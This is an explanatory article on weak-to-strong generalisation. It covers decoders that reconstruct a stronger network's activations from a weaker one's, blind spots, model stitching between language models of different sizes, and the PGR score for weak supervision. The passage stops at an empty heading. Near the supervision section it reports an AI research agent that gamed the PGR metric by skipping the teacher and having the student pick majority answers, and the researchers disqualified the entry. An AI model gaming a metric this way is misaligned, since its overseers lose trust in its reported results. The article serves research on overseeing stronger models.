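# Weak-to-Strong Generalisation: Do a Weaker Model's Blind Spots Limit How Well It Can Reconstruct or Supervise a Stronger Model?

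## What it means to reconstruct or to supervise a stronger model

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a neural network trained on labels from a less capable network becomes more accurate than the network that produced them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. The effect is slightly surprising because the weaker network may have no internal trace of things that the stronger one distinguishes easily. Whether this gap limits the result depends on whether the task is to predict the stronger network's internal activity from the weaker network's or to train the stronger network on the weaker one's answers.

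### Activations, layers and features

A neural network that identifies a bird's species from a photograph processes the photograph in layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixels, the second computes a new list from the first, and so on, until the last layer computes a probability for each species. The numbers are called activations, and the list that a layer computes for a photograph is that layer's representation of the photograph. Large language models process text in layers in the same way, and their lists contain thousands of numbers.

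A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode. Suppose that whenever the bird has a striped breast, the twelfth number in one layer's activations goes up a little, the fortieth goes down a lot, and the rest stay the same. That pattern of shifts is a direction in the space of possible activations, and how far the activations have moved along it measures how striped the breast is. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes a layer's activations as a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, each multiplied by the amount of that feature in the input.

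This picture is a working assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internals of networks, lists it among the field's hypotheses that nobody has yet rigorously proved. Researchers also use the word "feature" differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that some mean a single neuron, while others mean an entry in a dictionary of directions that a second network has learned. The direction is the most useful sense for comparing two networks, because they rarely spread a property over their neurons in the same way.

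### Two jobs for a weak model

When two bird classifiers both learn from correct labels, the more accurate one is the strong model and the other is the weak model.

In reconstruction, a researcher runs both models on the same photographs, records the weak activations w and the strong activations s, and fits a map g, the decoder, that predicts s from w without receiving the photograph. The residual, s − g(w), is the part of s that the decoder gets wrong, and a feature of the strong model that ends up there is a blind spot of the weak one. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, use "blind spot" in this sense and looked for the blind spots of one bird classifier by comparing it with a more accurate one.

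In supervision, the weak model is the teacher. It labels photographs with species names, and the strong model, now the student, trains on the photographs and those labels. The student computes its own features from each photograph and gets only the label from the teacher.

So a decoder has to find everything in w, while a student has to find very little in the labels.

### The limit on reconstruction

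If two photographs produce the same weak activations, a decoder must output the same guess for both, however powerful it is. When the score is squared error, the best single guess is the average of s over the inputs that share that w. The error that remains is the spread of s around its average. For any decoder g, writing E for the average over inputs:

E‖s − g(w)‖² = E[Var(s | w)] + E‖E[s | w] − g(w)‖²

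The left side is the decoder's mean squared error. Var(s | w) is the variance of s among inputs with the same w, summed over the entries of s if there are several. The last term measures how far the decoder's output is from the best guess, and it cannot be negative because it is a square. So no decoder can have a mean squared error below E[Var(s | w)], the average variance of s given w.

An example with four photographs, A, B, C and D, illustrates this. Each model has a single activation, and the weak model's activation has the same value for C and D.

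| Photograph | Weak activation w | Strong activation s | Best guess from w | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2. A decoder that guesses 5 for the last two photographs reduces the error on D but increases the error on C by more, so the mean rises to 2.5. Without w, the best constant guess is 3, which gives an error of 5. No decoder can therefore explain more than 60% of the variance in s from the weak activations.

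### Why the limit alone says little

If the weak model gave D an activation of 2.001 instead of 2, it would be practically the same classifier, but C and D would no longer tie, so the average variance of s given w would drop from 2 to zero. A decoder that stores a table (0 goes to 0, 1 to 4, 2 to 2, 2.001 to 6) would then reconstruct s perfectly. A decoder restricted to a straight line would hardly benefit, and its best error would stay at about 2.73.

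The limit applies only where inputs tie exactly or noise blurs them together, and language models seem almost never to produce exact ties. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for the transformer, the standard design of language models. Any two different prompts end in different activations with probability one if the components are smooth functions, the starting parameters are random and training runs for a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same final activations in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart, compared with the threshold of one millionth they had set for a tie.

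Nikolaou and colleagues then built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from a model's recorded activations, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It tries candidates for the next token, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose activations match the recorded ones. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using the small version of GPT-2, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position in the text. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the final position alone remains unsolved, although the theorem guarantees that only one prompt matches the activations there. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between whether a unique answer exists and how hard it is to compute.

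For reconstruction the consequence is awkward. A sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the text from the weak activations, run the strong model on that text, and output s with no error at all. By that standard a weak language model has no blind spots whatever. But such a decoder contains the whole strong model, and the weak activations have served only as a roundabout copy of the prompt. (The theorem covers text. Whether it extends to transformers that process images is open.)

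Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already made this point with a different argument. They showed that if every sentence gets its own activations, the activations of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that researchers who want to know how much information is present should use the best-performing decoder they can find. That advice is sound for measuring information but close to useless for finding blind spots, because the answer would nearly always be that there are none. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a related procedure, matching the internals of networks to the steps of an algorithm, and put no restriction on the matching map. They proved that under fairly weak assumptions any network then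 matches any algorithm, and in experiments they got a perfect score on language models with random parameters, which could not do the task at all.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that takes the reader's abilities into account. It fixes a set of permitted predictors. The usable information in w about s is how much better the best permitted predictor that receives w predicts s than the best permitted predictor that ignores w. An encrypted message holds as much classical information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, but it holds almost no usable information for anyone who cannot break the cipher. Enlarging the permitted set can only reduce the uncertainty that remains. For linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information reduces to the share of variance that a linear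 regression explains, multiplied by the total variance.

With the four photographs, that share is about 45% for a straight line, both before and after the small change to D. For unrestricted decoders, it rises from 60% to 100%. So the claim that the weak model is blind to this feature is incomplete unless it specifies the class of decoders.

The choice of decoder matters in practice as well as in toy cases. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports attempts to read a task's answer out of a language model's intermediate activations, in 72 combinations of model and task. Applying the model's own output map to these activations was enough in 61 of them. Rescaling and shifting each activation first added one more, and a small nonlinear network added another five. No decoder worked in the remaining five. Because a flexible decoder can learn shortcuts of its own, the nonlinear one also had to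 beat a control score, and in six cases it appeared to succeed but did not beat the control. This test stayed inside single models, but the same problem applies to decoding one model from another, where a weak decoder will produce some false blind spots and a strong one some false reconstructions.

### Prediction in one direction only

Reconstruction can also work better in one direction than the other. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) give the example of the parabola y = x², where x determines y but y determines x only up to its sign.

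Let x be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let y = x². If y is 4, x is either 2 or −2, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint, 0. The best guess is also 0 when y is 1. The mean squared error is therefore 2.5, the same as the variance of x, so knowing y doesn't reduce the error even though it narrows four possible values to two. Predicting y from x gives zero error if the decoder can square a number. A linear decoder explains none of the variance in either direction, because the parabola is symmetric about 0, so the asymmetry appears only with a richer class of decoders.

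If a strong model encodes x and a weak one encodes only y, we can reconstruct the weak model's activations from the strong model's but not the reverse, because the weak model has a blind spot for the sign of x. Some components of a weak model's activations can also be impossible to reconstruct from the strong model's. These components, which Liang and colleagues call unreliable features, often look like noise.

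Acevedo and colleagues found the expected asymmetry between two language models, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters and Llama3-8b with 8 billion. For each English sentence, they found its nearest neighbour in one model's activations and checked how close that neighbour was in the other's, without fitting a decoder. At intermediate depths, up to about halfway through the networks, each model predicted the other equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama3-8b far better than Llama3-8b predicted DeepSeek-V3. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it shows that such gaps occur but gives little evidence of how common they are.

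### Supervision and how to score it

None of these limits applies directly to a student. Suppose two bird species differ only in the stripes on the breast, and the teacher has no feature for stripes but can use faint cues elsewhere to name each species correctly 70% of the time, with random mistakes. A student that already separates striped from plain birds, and settles on one name for each group, will choose the name that most of the group's labels give and so classify every bird correctly. The labels are enough for the student to match each name to the right group, even though no decoder restricted to the teacher's faint cues could reconstruct the stripe feature.

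The good outcome depends on the teacher's mistakes being haphazard. If the teacher misnames every bird with a striped breast, the student can represent that pattern and learn the error as easily as the truth. Burns and colleagues note that the errors of real weak models do depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The blind spot that matters in a teacher is therefore a part of the correct answer that its labels cannot express.

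They still give a reason for optimism. A strong model has already learned a great deal from general data, so the teacher's labels only have to elicit a skill, meaning get the model to use what it already knows, rather than teach a new one. But training on weak labels also rewards the strong model for copying the teacher, errors included. Experiments are needed to show which tendency prevails.

The standard experiment has three steps. The researchers first train a small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples. They then train the strong model on those weak labels. Finally they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, and the performance of this copy is the strong ceiling. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

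PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a strong ceiling of 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student scores 0 if it matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its teacher. The same ten-point improvement would give a PGR of only 0.33 under a ceiling of 90%, so the accuracies are worth reporting too. Computing the PGR also requires correct labels, which will be missing when people cannot judge the answers.

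Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to raise it on a task of judging chat responses, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' best methods then gave no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's account of the same study, also describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. The researchers disqualified the entry, but it exposes a weakness of PGR, which measures how well the student did but not whether the teacher contributed.

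### Why the question matters

Developers steer present-day models largely by having people rate their outputs, which works when people can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code and nobody can tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. Anthropic gives the same example, and in its study the weak model stands in for people and the strong model for the smarter systems they may one day have to oversee. People would then be judging work that depends on distinctions they do not represent. If the limit on reconstruction also applied to supervision, their labels could never bring out the distinctions that only the model represents. Otherwise, imperfect human judgement might be enough to draw good behaviour out of a model that already has the relevant knowledge, as long as the model does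 not also learn the human mistakes.

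## AlexNet and ResNet-34: measuring a weak network's blind spots

Liang and colleagues, who introduced the terms "blind spot" and "unreliable feature", were looking for flaws that a network's accuracy on test images would not reveal. Their weak model was AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Their strong model was ResNet-34, a later network with 34 layers. They assumed that the strong model's features were close to ideal for the task, so they treated any mismatch between the two networks as a flaw in AlexNet.

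Two networks can encode the same information with different activations. Liang and colleagues give the example of shuffling one layer's activations and adjusting the next layer to unshuffle them, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. A fair comparison therefore needs a decoder that can at least undo a shuffle, but it is harder to decide how much more the decoder should be able to do.

### A decoder that counts its nonlinear steps

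Instead of settling on one class of decoders, Liang and colleagues built a decoder out of several branches and recorded how much each branch contributed. Let x be the activations of the source network and x* those of the target. With at most two nonlinear steps, the decoder g is:

g(x) = W₀[x + p₁ ReLU(h₁)]

h₁ = W₁[x + p₂ ReLU(h₂)]

h₂ = W₂x

Here W₀, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices (convolutions, for image networks), and p₁ and p₂ are single learned numbers. ReLU, the nonlinear step, replaces negative entries with zero. Before the ReLU, the decoder also rescales every entry of h₁ and h₂ to unit variance, a step the formulas omit.

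If p₁ is zero, only W₀x remains and the decoder is linear. If p₁ is not zero but p₂ is, the activations can also take a path through one ReLU, and if neither is zero there is a third path through two. A decoder with K such steps has K + 1 branches, with 0 to K nonlinear layers. Training minimises

‖g(x) − x*‖² + λ(p₁² + p₂²)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using the nonlinear branches, so the decoder relies on them only where they reduce the error enough to pay for it. After training, the target splits into a sum:

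x* = x⁽⁰⁾ + x⁽¹⁾ + x⁽²⁾ + r

The term x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the contribution of the branch with k nonlinear layers, and r is the residual. Liang and colleagues call x⁽ᵏ⁾ the part of the target that is consistent with the source at order k. Order 0 is the strictest because a linear map only rearranges what is already in the source. Each added nonlinear layer allows more of what they call guessing. In the earlier parabola example, where x is −2, −1, 1 or 2, y = x² is consistent with x at order 1 but not at order 0. One ReLU layer can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and x² equals 3|x| − 2 for those four values.

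The split between orders is only approximate. For a given image, a ReLU either passes an entry or sets it to zero, so the formula multiplies out into one term per branch. But h₂ partly determines which entries of h₁ pass, so the order-1 term still depends somewhat on the second nonlinear step. The size of the residual also depends on λ, since a larger λ pushes the decoder towards a linear map. Liang and colleagues set λ by hand, to 0.1 in most experiments and to 8.0 for AlexNet's features, which they considered unusually noisy.

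### The bird experiment

The two networks learned to name bird species from CUB200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 species. Liang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird. AlexNet got 56.97% of the test images right and ResNet-34 got 73.09%. The researchers compared the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with the last output of ResNet-34 that forms a 14 × 14 grid, with 256 numbers at each position, because the two grids were similar in size.

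They then ran the decoder in both directions, from AlexNet to ResNet-34 to find AlexNet's blind spots and from ResNet-34 to AlexNet to find its unreliable features. From pictures of the blind spots they concluded that AlexNet mainly encoded the look of the bird's head and ignored the rest. (The caption has "hand", presumably a misprint.)

In the first of two accuracy tests, adding the blind spots back to the reconstruction and training a classifier on the sum raised accuracy by 16.1%. In the second, removing the unreliable features from AlexNet's activations raised accuracy from 60.3% to 65.6%. Both results support the labels less strongly than they appear to.

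### Adding the blind spots back

Adding the residual back to the reconstruction gives exactly x*, ResNet-34's own activations, so a classifier trained on the sum is trained on ResNet-34's features. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 56.97 plus 16.1 is 73.07, almost exactly ResNet-34's score.

The result would have been the same with any decoder. A broken decoder that outputs only zeros would make all of ResNet-34 a "blind spot", and adding it back would still gain 16.1 points. So the test measures the gap in accuracy between the two networks, which was already known. We can still infer that the residual contains information useful for naming birds, because a classifier on AlexNet's own features reached only 60.3%. But a more flexible decoder might have recovered some of that information from AlexNet, so the result does not establish a limit. A more informative test would compare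 a classifier trained on g(x) alone with one trained on x*, for several decoders.

### Removing the unreliable features

The "cleaned" AlexNet activations in the second test are the output of a decoder that receives ResNet-34's activations. They can therefore contain information that AlexNet never had.

Suppose half the birds have striped breasts, and one AlexNet activation is meant to be 1 for striped birds and 0 for plain ones but is wrong at random 30% of the time. Suppose also that ResNet-34 separates the two groups perfectly. The decoder can't predict AlexNet's random errors, so it minimises squared error by outputting 0.7 for every striped bird and 0.3 for every plain one. This discards 84% of the activation's variance (0.21 out of 0.25) as unreliable. But the cleaned activation now distinguishes striped birds from plain ones 100% of the time instead of 70%, because the decoder has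 used ResNet-34's separation of the two groups to average out AlexNet's errors.

The student in the previous section, which settled on one name for each group of birds, benefited in the same way. So the rise from 60.3% to 65.6% may be better evidence about supervision than about AlexNet's features, because a map from strong features to weak targets can turn out better than the targets. We can't tell from the two accuracies how much of the 5.3-point rise comes from knowledge imported from the strong features and how much from removing noise.

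Another of Liang and colleagues' experiments avoids the problem. They trained pairs of networks of the same design from different random starting parameters, reconstructed network B's features from network A's, and trained a classifier on the reconstruction. The reconstruction is computed from A's features alone, so it can't contain any information about the image that A lacks. The classifier still beat the better of the two networks in all five cases, by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points with the best choice of orders. Discarding what two equally good networks disagree about seems to help a little, perhaps because it reduces overfitting.

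### Two copies of the same network

Liang and colleagues also compared networks that differ only in their random starting parameters, to test how stable training is. This comparison serves as a control for the diagnosis of AlexNet, because two such networks should leave almost no residual if a residual measured missing knowledge. The table gives each component's share of the variance, calculated from the variances they report. VGG-16 is another image classifier, with 16 layers, and "conv" marks a convolutional layer.

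| Layer | Linear branch | One nonlinear layer | Two nonlinear layers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 82% | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 69% | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 81% | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 78% | 3% | 0% | 19% |
| ResNet-34, last conv | 19% | 3% | 1% | 78% |

Between two equally trained networks of the same architecture, the unreconstructed share is 0.116 for AlexNet's conv5, the layer used in the diagnosis, and 0.776 for ResNet-34. By the definition of a blind spot, each ResNet-34 would be blind to more than three quarters of what the other encodes, although neither is better. A residual between AlexNet and ResNet-34 must therefore include both knowledge that AlexNet lacks and differences that arose by chance.

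The 0.776 can't simply be subtracted as a baseline, because the control doesn't match the experiment closely enough. It uses ResNet-34's last convolutional layer instead of the 14 × 14 grid. Its networks may also have been much worse, since the ResNet-34s that Liang and colleagues trained from scratch for their other tests classified only about 31% of the birds correctly. For the AlexNet–ResNet pair, they report pictures and accuracies but no share of variance to compare.

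The unreconstructed share of 0.776 for ResNet-34 is odd. It fell to 0.275 when Liang and colleagues trained two ResNet-34s on different halves of the photographs, while the share for AlexNet and VGG-16 hardly changed. They attribute the instability of deep networks to overfitting on a small dataset, but halving the dataset should make overfitting worse.

Later work suggests another explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it on these networks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied networks that are large for their training set. In many of their layers, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, and a small group of images that share a simple feature produces it. In one 164-layer ResNet these images had blue backgrounds, and in a copy trained from another random start they had white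 ones. Leaving out the 10% of images that contributed most made the pattern disappear in all three copies examined. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had already found that such layers differ greatly between copies, while smaller networks without the pattern resemble each other. A share of variance could therefore be very high because two networks react strongly to different background colours, which has little to do with recognising birds.

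### Variance and usefulness

The difficulty arises because squared error weights a feature by its variance, not by how much the network relies on it. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a technique called stitching. They took two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. They ran images through the first layers of one, passed the activations through a linear map with a constant shift, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the other. They then measured the combined network's accuracy.

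Csiszárik and colleagues fitted the map in two ways. One minimised the squared difference from the second network's activations, as a decoder does. The other trained the map to make the combined network give the second network's answers, without regard to that difference. On a 20-layer ResNet, the second method nearly matched the original network's accuracy, while the first did much worse and failed entirely at several layers. When they started from the least-squares map of a smaller network and trained it on the answers, the share of variance explained fell as performance rose. It had to fall, because the least-squares map already explains as much variance as a linear map can. Still, the result shows that a map can explain less variance and preserve more of the information the second network uses.

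Stitching is not a clean replacement for the residual, however, because a map trained on the task can hide a blind spot, while a map trained on squared error can make one appear where there is none. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could be highly accurate when a late layer of one was stitched to a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the map finds activations that differ from the expected ones but happen to give similar results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes a related failure, in which the map uses a cue in the images that neither network had learned to use.

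### Pruned and distilled networks

The chance differences should be smaller when one network is derived from the other. Liang and colleagues compressed a VGG-16 trained on the birds by deleting parameters, then reconstructed the original network's features from the compressed network's. Even when they had deleted 93.3% of the parameters, the features they could not reconstruct looked to them like trivial details and noise. They judged this from pictures, but it agrees with the stitching results in suggesting that a residual can consist largely of things the network hardly needs.

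They also examined repeated distillation, in which each new network learns from both the correct labels and the previous network's outputs. They trained a VGG-16 and four further generations, took the newest network as the target, and measured what each earlier generation failed to reconstruct. This residual shrank with each generation, which they interpret as knowledge gradually accumulating. But imitation alone could produce the same trend. The fifth generation learned directly from the fourth's outputs, while the first is four steps removed, so we would expect the fourth to resemble the fifth more even if it had learned nothing extra.

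The most convincing check used two VGG-16 networks deliberately trained to make different distinctions. One learned to tell apart 320 bird species and dog breeds, and the other learned only to tell birds from dogs. The first network reconstructed more of the second's features than the second did of the first's.

### Looking for individual missing concepts

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, address several of these problems by replacing the single residual with a list of concepts. For each class of object, they cut images into patches and factor a network's activations into ten concepts, each strong in some patches and weak in others. A sparse linear decoder then predicts each concept's strength from the other network's activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. As a baseline,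 they also predict each network's concepts from its own activations, to measure how much error comes from the method itself. This baseline matters because a decoder can fail even when its input contains the information it needs. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, note that even a decoder that takes the image itself as input and has as many nonlinear layers as the target network does not learn all the target's features in practice.

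Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether a poorly predicted concept matters by replacing its real strengths with the predicted ones and running the rest of the network. When the network relied heavily on a concept, worse predictions changed its output more. They made no difference for unimportant concepts.

One test of the method used a deliberately created blind spot. Two ResNet-18 networks learned to classify birds from photographs, some of which had pink squares pasted onto them. In the first network's training images, the square appeared only on pictures of the common eider, a sea duck, so it helped identify the species. In the second network's images, it appeared on random birds and was no help. The second network's activations did not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about zero), but they predicted two other eider concepts well.

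The comparison of ordinary networks used ResNet-18 and the more accurate ResNet-50 (70.6% and 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes). ResNet-50 had a concept for volleyball players in action, with hands and arms near the net. The best prediction of that concept from ResNet-18 responded instead to balls high in the air and close-ups of nets, so it seems to be a combination of related features. This finding is much more specific than a share of variance, but it applies only to a linear decoder.

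Chance differences were small in some of their comparisons and substantial in others. Two ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed had highly similar concepts, unlike the two ResNet-34s above. In another test, they further trained DINO and MAE, two networks pretrained without labels in different ways, on birds. The average correlation between the two networks was 0.80. It was 0.89 between two copies of DINO that were further trained with different seeds, so about half of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appeared without any difference in pretraining.

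A network can also be much weaker without having many more blind spots. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without any of the 169 classes of waterbirds in their dataset, then refitted only its final classifier on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for a network trained on all the birds, but they were surprised to find that it had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than a network with a different seed. The result suggests that features learned from other birds carry over to waterbirds fairly well, and that the lost accuracy depends on details too small to show up as missing concepts.

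### Features that only the weaker network has

The other half of the diagnosis, that whatever the strong network lacks is unreliable, also has counterexamples. ResNet-50 has a concept for hands lifting a barbell, which matters to its decisions. Kondapaneni and colleagues could not predict it from ViT-S, a network of a different design that is slightly more accurate (81.3%). The original definition would make this an unreliable feature of ResNet-50, but nothing suggests it is noise. However, the definition was meant for a strong network that clearly outperforms the weak one, and these two are close in accuracy.

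The problem persists when the accuracy gap is larger. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede et al., 2023) compared 466 random pairs of networks trained on ImageNet. Even when one network was up to 20 percentage points less accurate, it correctly classified some images that the better network got wrong, amounting to about 2% of all images. Guessing would give about 0.1%. These successes were concentrated in a few groups of related classes, which suggests that the weaker network specialised in them. The paper compared predictions, not activations, so it did not show that the features behind these successes would end up in a residual. But a procedure that discards everything the stronger network cannot reconstruct risks discarding some of those features.

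In 2020, Ren and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original study, redefined a reliable feature as one that three networks share, meaning that linear maps can convert each network's version into the others'. Two of the three are high-performing reference networks that stay the same whichever network is being examined. This makes the result less dependent on the quirks of a single strong model. The definition still uses agreement as evidence that a feature is correct, so it would accept an error that all three networks learned from the same photographs and reject a correct feature that only one of them learned.

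## Small and large language models: predicting activations in both directions

AlexNet and ResNet-34 differ in design as well as accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of their mismatch comes from AlexNet being weaker. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers often release them in families of several sizes, with similar designs and the same training data. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits maps in both directions between the activations of a small and a larger model from each of three families.

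### Stitching a small model to a larger one

Chen and colleagues used stitching, the technique described above for image classifiers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from 2015, in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

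In a language model, the activations to map are those of the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output. Let w be this list at one layer of the small model and s the list at one layer of the large model. Chen and colleagues fitted an upward map U, which predicts s from w, and a downward map D, which predicts w from s:

U(w) = wP↑ + b↑

D(s) = sP↓ + b↓

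Each P is a matrix and each b is a constant shift, so the maps are affine, meaning linear apart from the shift. Training minimises four errors at once:

‖U(w) − s‖² + ‖D(s) − w‖² + α‖D(U(w)) − w‖² + α‖U(D(s)) − s‖²

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors in the two directions. The last two are the errors after mapping activations to the other model and back, starting from either model. Minimising them brings the maps closer to undoing each other. Chen and colleagues set α to 1. They picked the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with those of the chosen layer of the smaller one, then fitted the maps on 180,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

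To test a map, they ran new text through one model up to the chosen layer, applied the map, and let the other model finish the computation. The score is the next-token loss, which is the average negative log probability that the combined model assigns to the correct next token. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.28 to about 4%. The percentages in the table compare each loss with the loss of the model that finishes the computation.

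| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small to large | Large to small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

### What the losses show

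The Gemma pair has the clearest asymmetry. When the first part of the 9B model feeds the last part of the 2B model, the loss is 2.73, not far above the 2.52 that the 2B model achieves alone. In the other direction, the loss is 3.28, much worse than either model alone. We would expect a result like this if the 9B model's activations contained most of the information in the 2B model's activations, but not the reverse.

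But missing information can't be the whole explanation. The 2B model's activations at the stitched layer are good enough for its own remaining layers to reach 2.52. The stitched model falls short of the 9B model by 0.92, so 0.76 of that gap seems to come from the conversion rather than from anything the small model lacks. The small model may arrange its features in a way that no affine map can convert. The training objective may also be part of the cause, since Chen and colleagues minimised squared error to avoid the extra computation of training through the remaining layers. In the stitched ResNets of Csiszárik and colleagues, maps fitted by minimising squared error did much worse than maps trained on the network's outputs.

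Width might also explain the upward loss. The small model's lists are shorter, so an affine map from them can reach only part of the larger model's space. The round trip in the last column tests this by compressing the 9B model's activations to the small model's width, then expanding them with the same upward map. The resulting loss is 2.66, which is 0.30 above the 9B model's own, compared with 0.92 above it when the upward map is applied to real 2B activations. Width alone therefore does not explain the upward loss, and the same holds for the other two pairs.

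The round trip had an advantage, though, because it was a training objective. The small model's activations may hardly use some directions in its space. The downward map could store information about the 9B model in those directions at a small scale, where it adds little error, and the upward map could then magnify it. The round trip therefore shows how much of this information can fit into the small model's width, but it doesn't show how much of it the small model computes.

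In GPT-2 the asymmetry nearly disappears. The upward result of 3.08 almost equals the small model's own 3.07, and the relative losses in the two directions are 11% and 9.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the worse model, usually the smaller one, limits the combined model. That describes GPT-2 well, but in Pythia and Gemma the upward stitch does worse than the small model alone, so something else also adds to the loss.

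All three comparisons pair models of different sizes. Without a control that pairs two copies of one network, we can't tell how much of each loss would remain between two equally good models. For ResNet-34, that control left a large residual.

### Moving a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a model's activations w as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, f = σ(wW₁ + b₁), where σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations as fW₂ + b₂. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually train a new one for every model.

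Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from the small models to the larger ones without further training. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the small model's SAE, and mapped the result back. Because the maps are affine, these three steps are equivalent to a single SAE for the large model, with encoder matrix P↓W₁, decoder matrix W₂P↑, and shifts adjusted accordingly.

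The transferred SAEs left much more of the variance unexplained than the originals did. In Gemma, the unexplained share rose from 0.21 for the original SAE on the 2B model to 0.42 for the transferred one on the 9B model. It rose from 0.11 to 0.39 in GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 in Pythia. Part of the reason is that the transferred SAE can read and write only as many independent directions as the small model has, so it misses everything in the remaining directions of the larger space.

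The 0.42 figure measures how well the 2B model's features describe the 9B model's activations. It doesn't measure the size of the 2B model's blind spot, because the transferred SAE receives the 9B model's own activations and the test never runs the 2B model on the text.

The transferred SAEs provide some evidence about the round trip. In GPT-2, mapping the larger model's activations down and back up raises the loss by only 0.04, and replacing the small model's activations with its SAE's output raises the loss by only 0.08. Doing both, as the transferred SAE does, raises it by 0.96. The small SAE evidently reconstructs real activations of GPT-2 small well but those mapped down from GPT-2 medium badly, even though the mapped activations retain nearly all the information the larger model uses. This fits the suspicion that the maps store much of that information in parts of the small model's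 activation space that its own features don't cover. In Gemma the corresponding increases are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.85. The first two roughly add up to the third, so the same argument does not apply.

An SAE that started training from a transferred dictionary needed 30–50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M than one that started from random parameters. This figure includes the computation used to fit the maps, which is about 1% of that used to train the SAE, but excludes the computation used to train the original SAE on the small model. The saving disappeared when the dictionaries were small.

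### Moving probes and steering vectors

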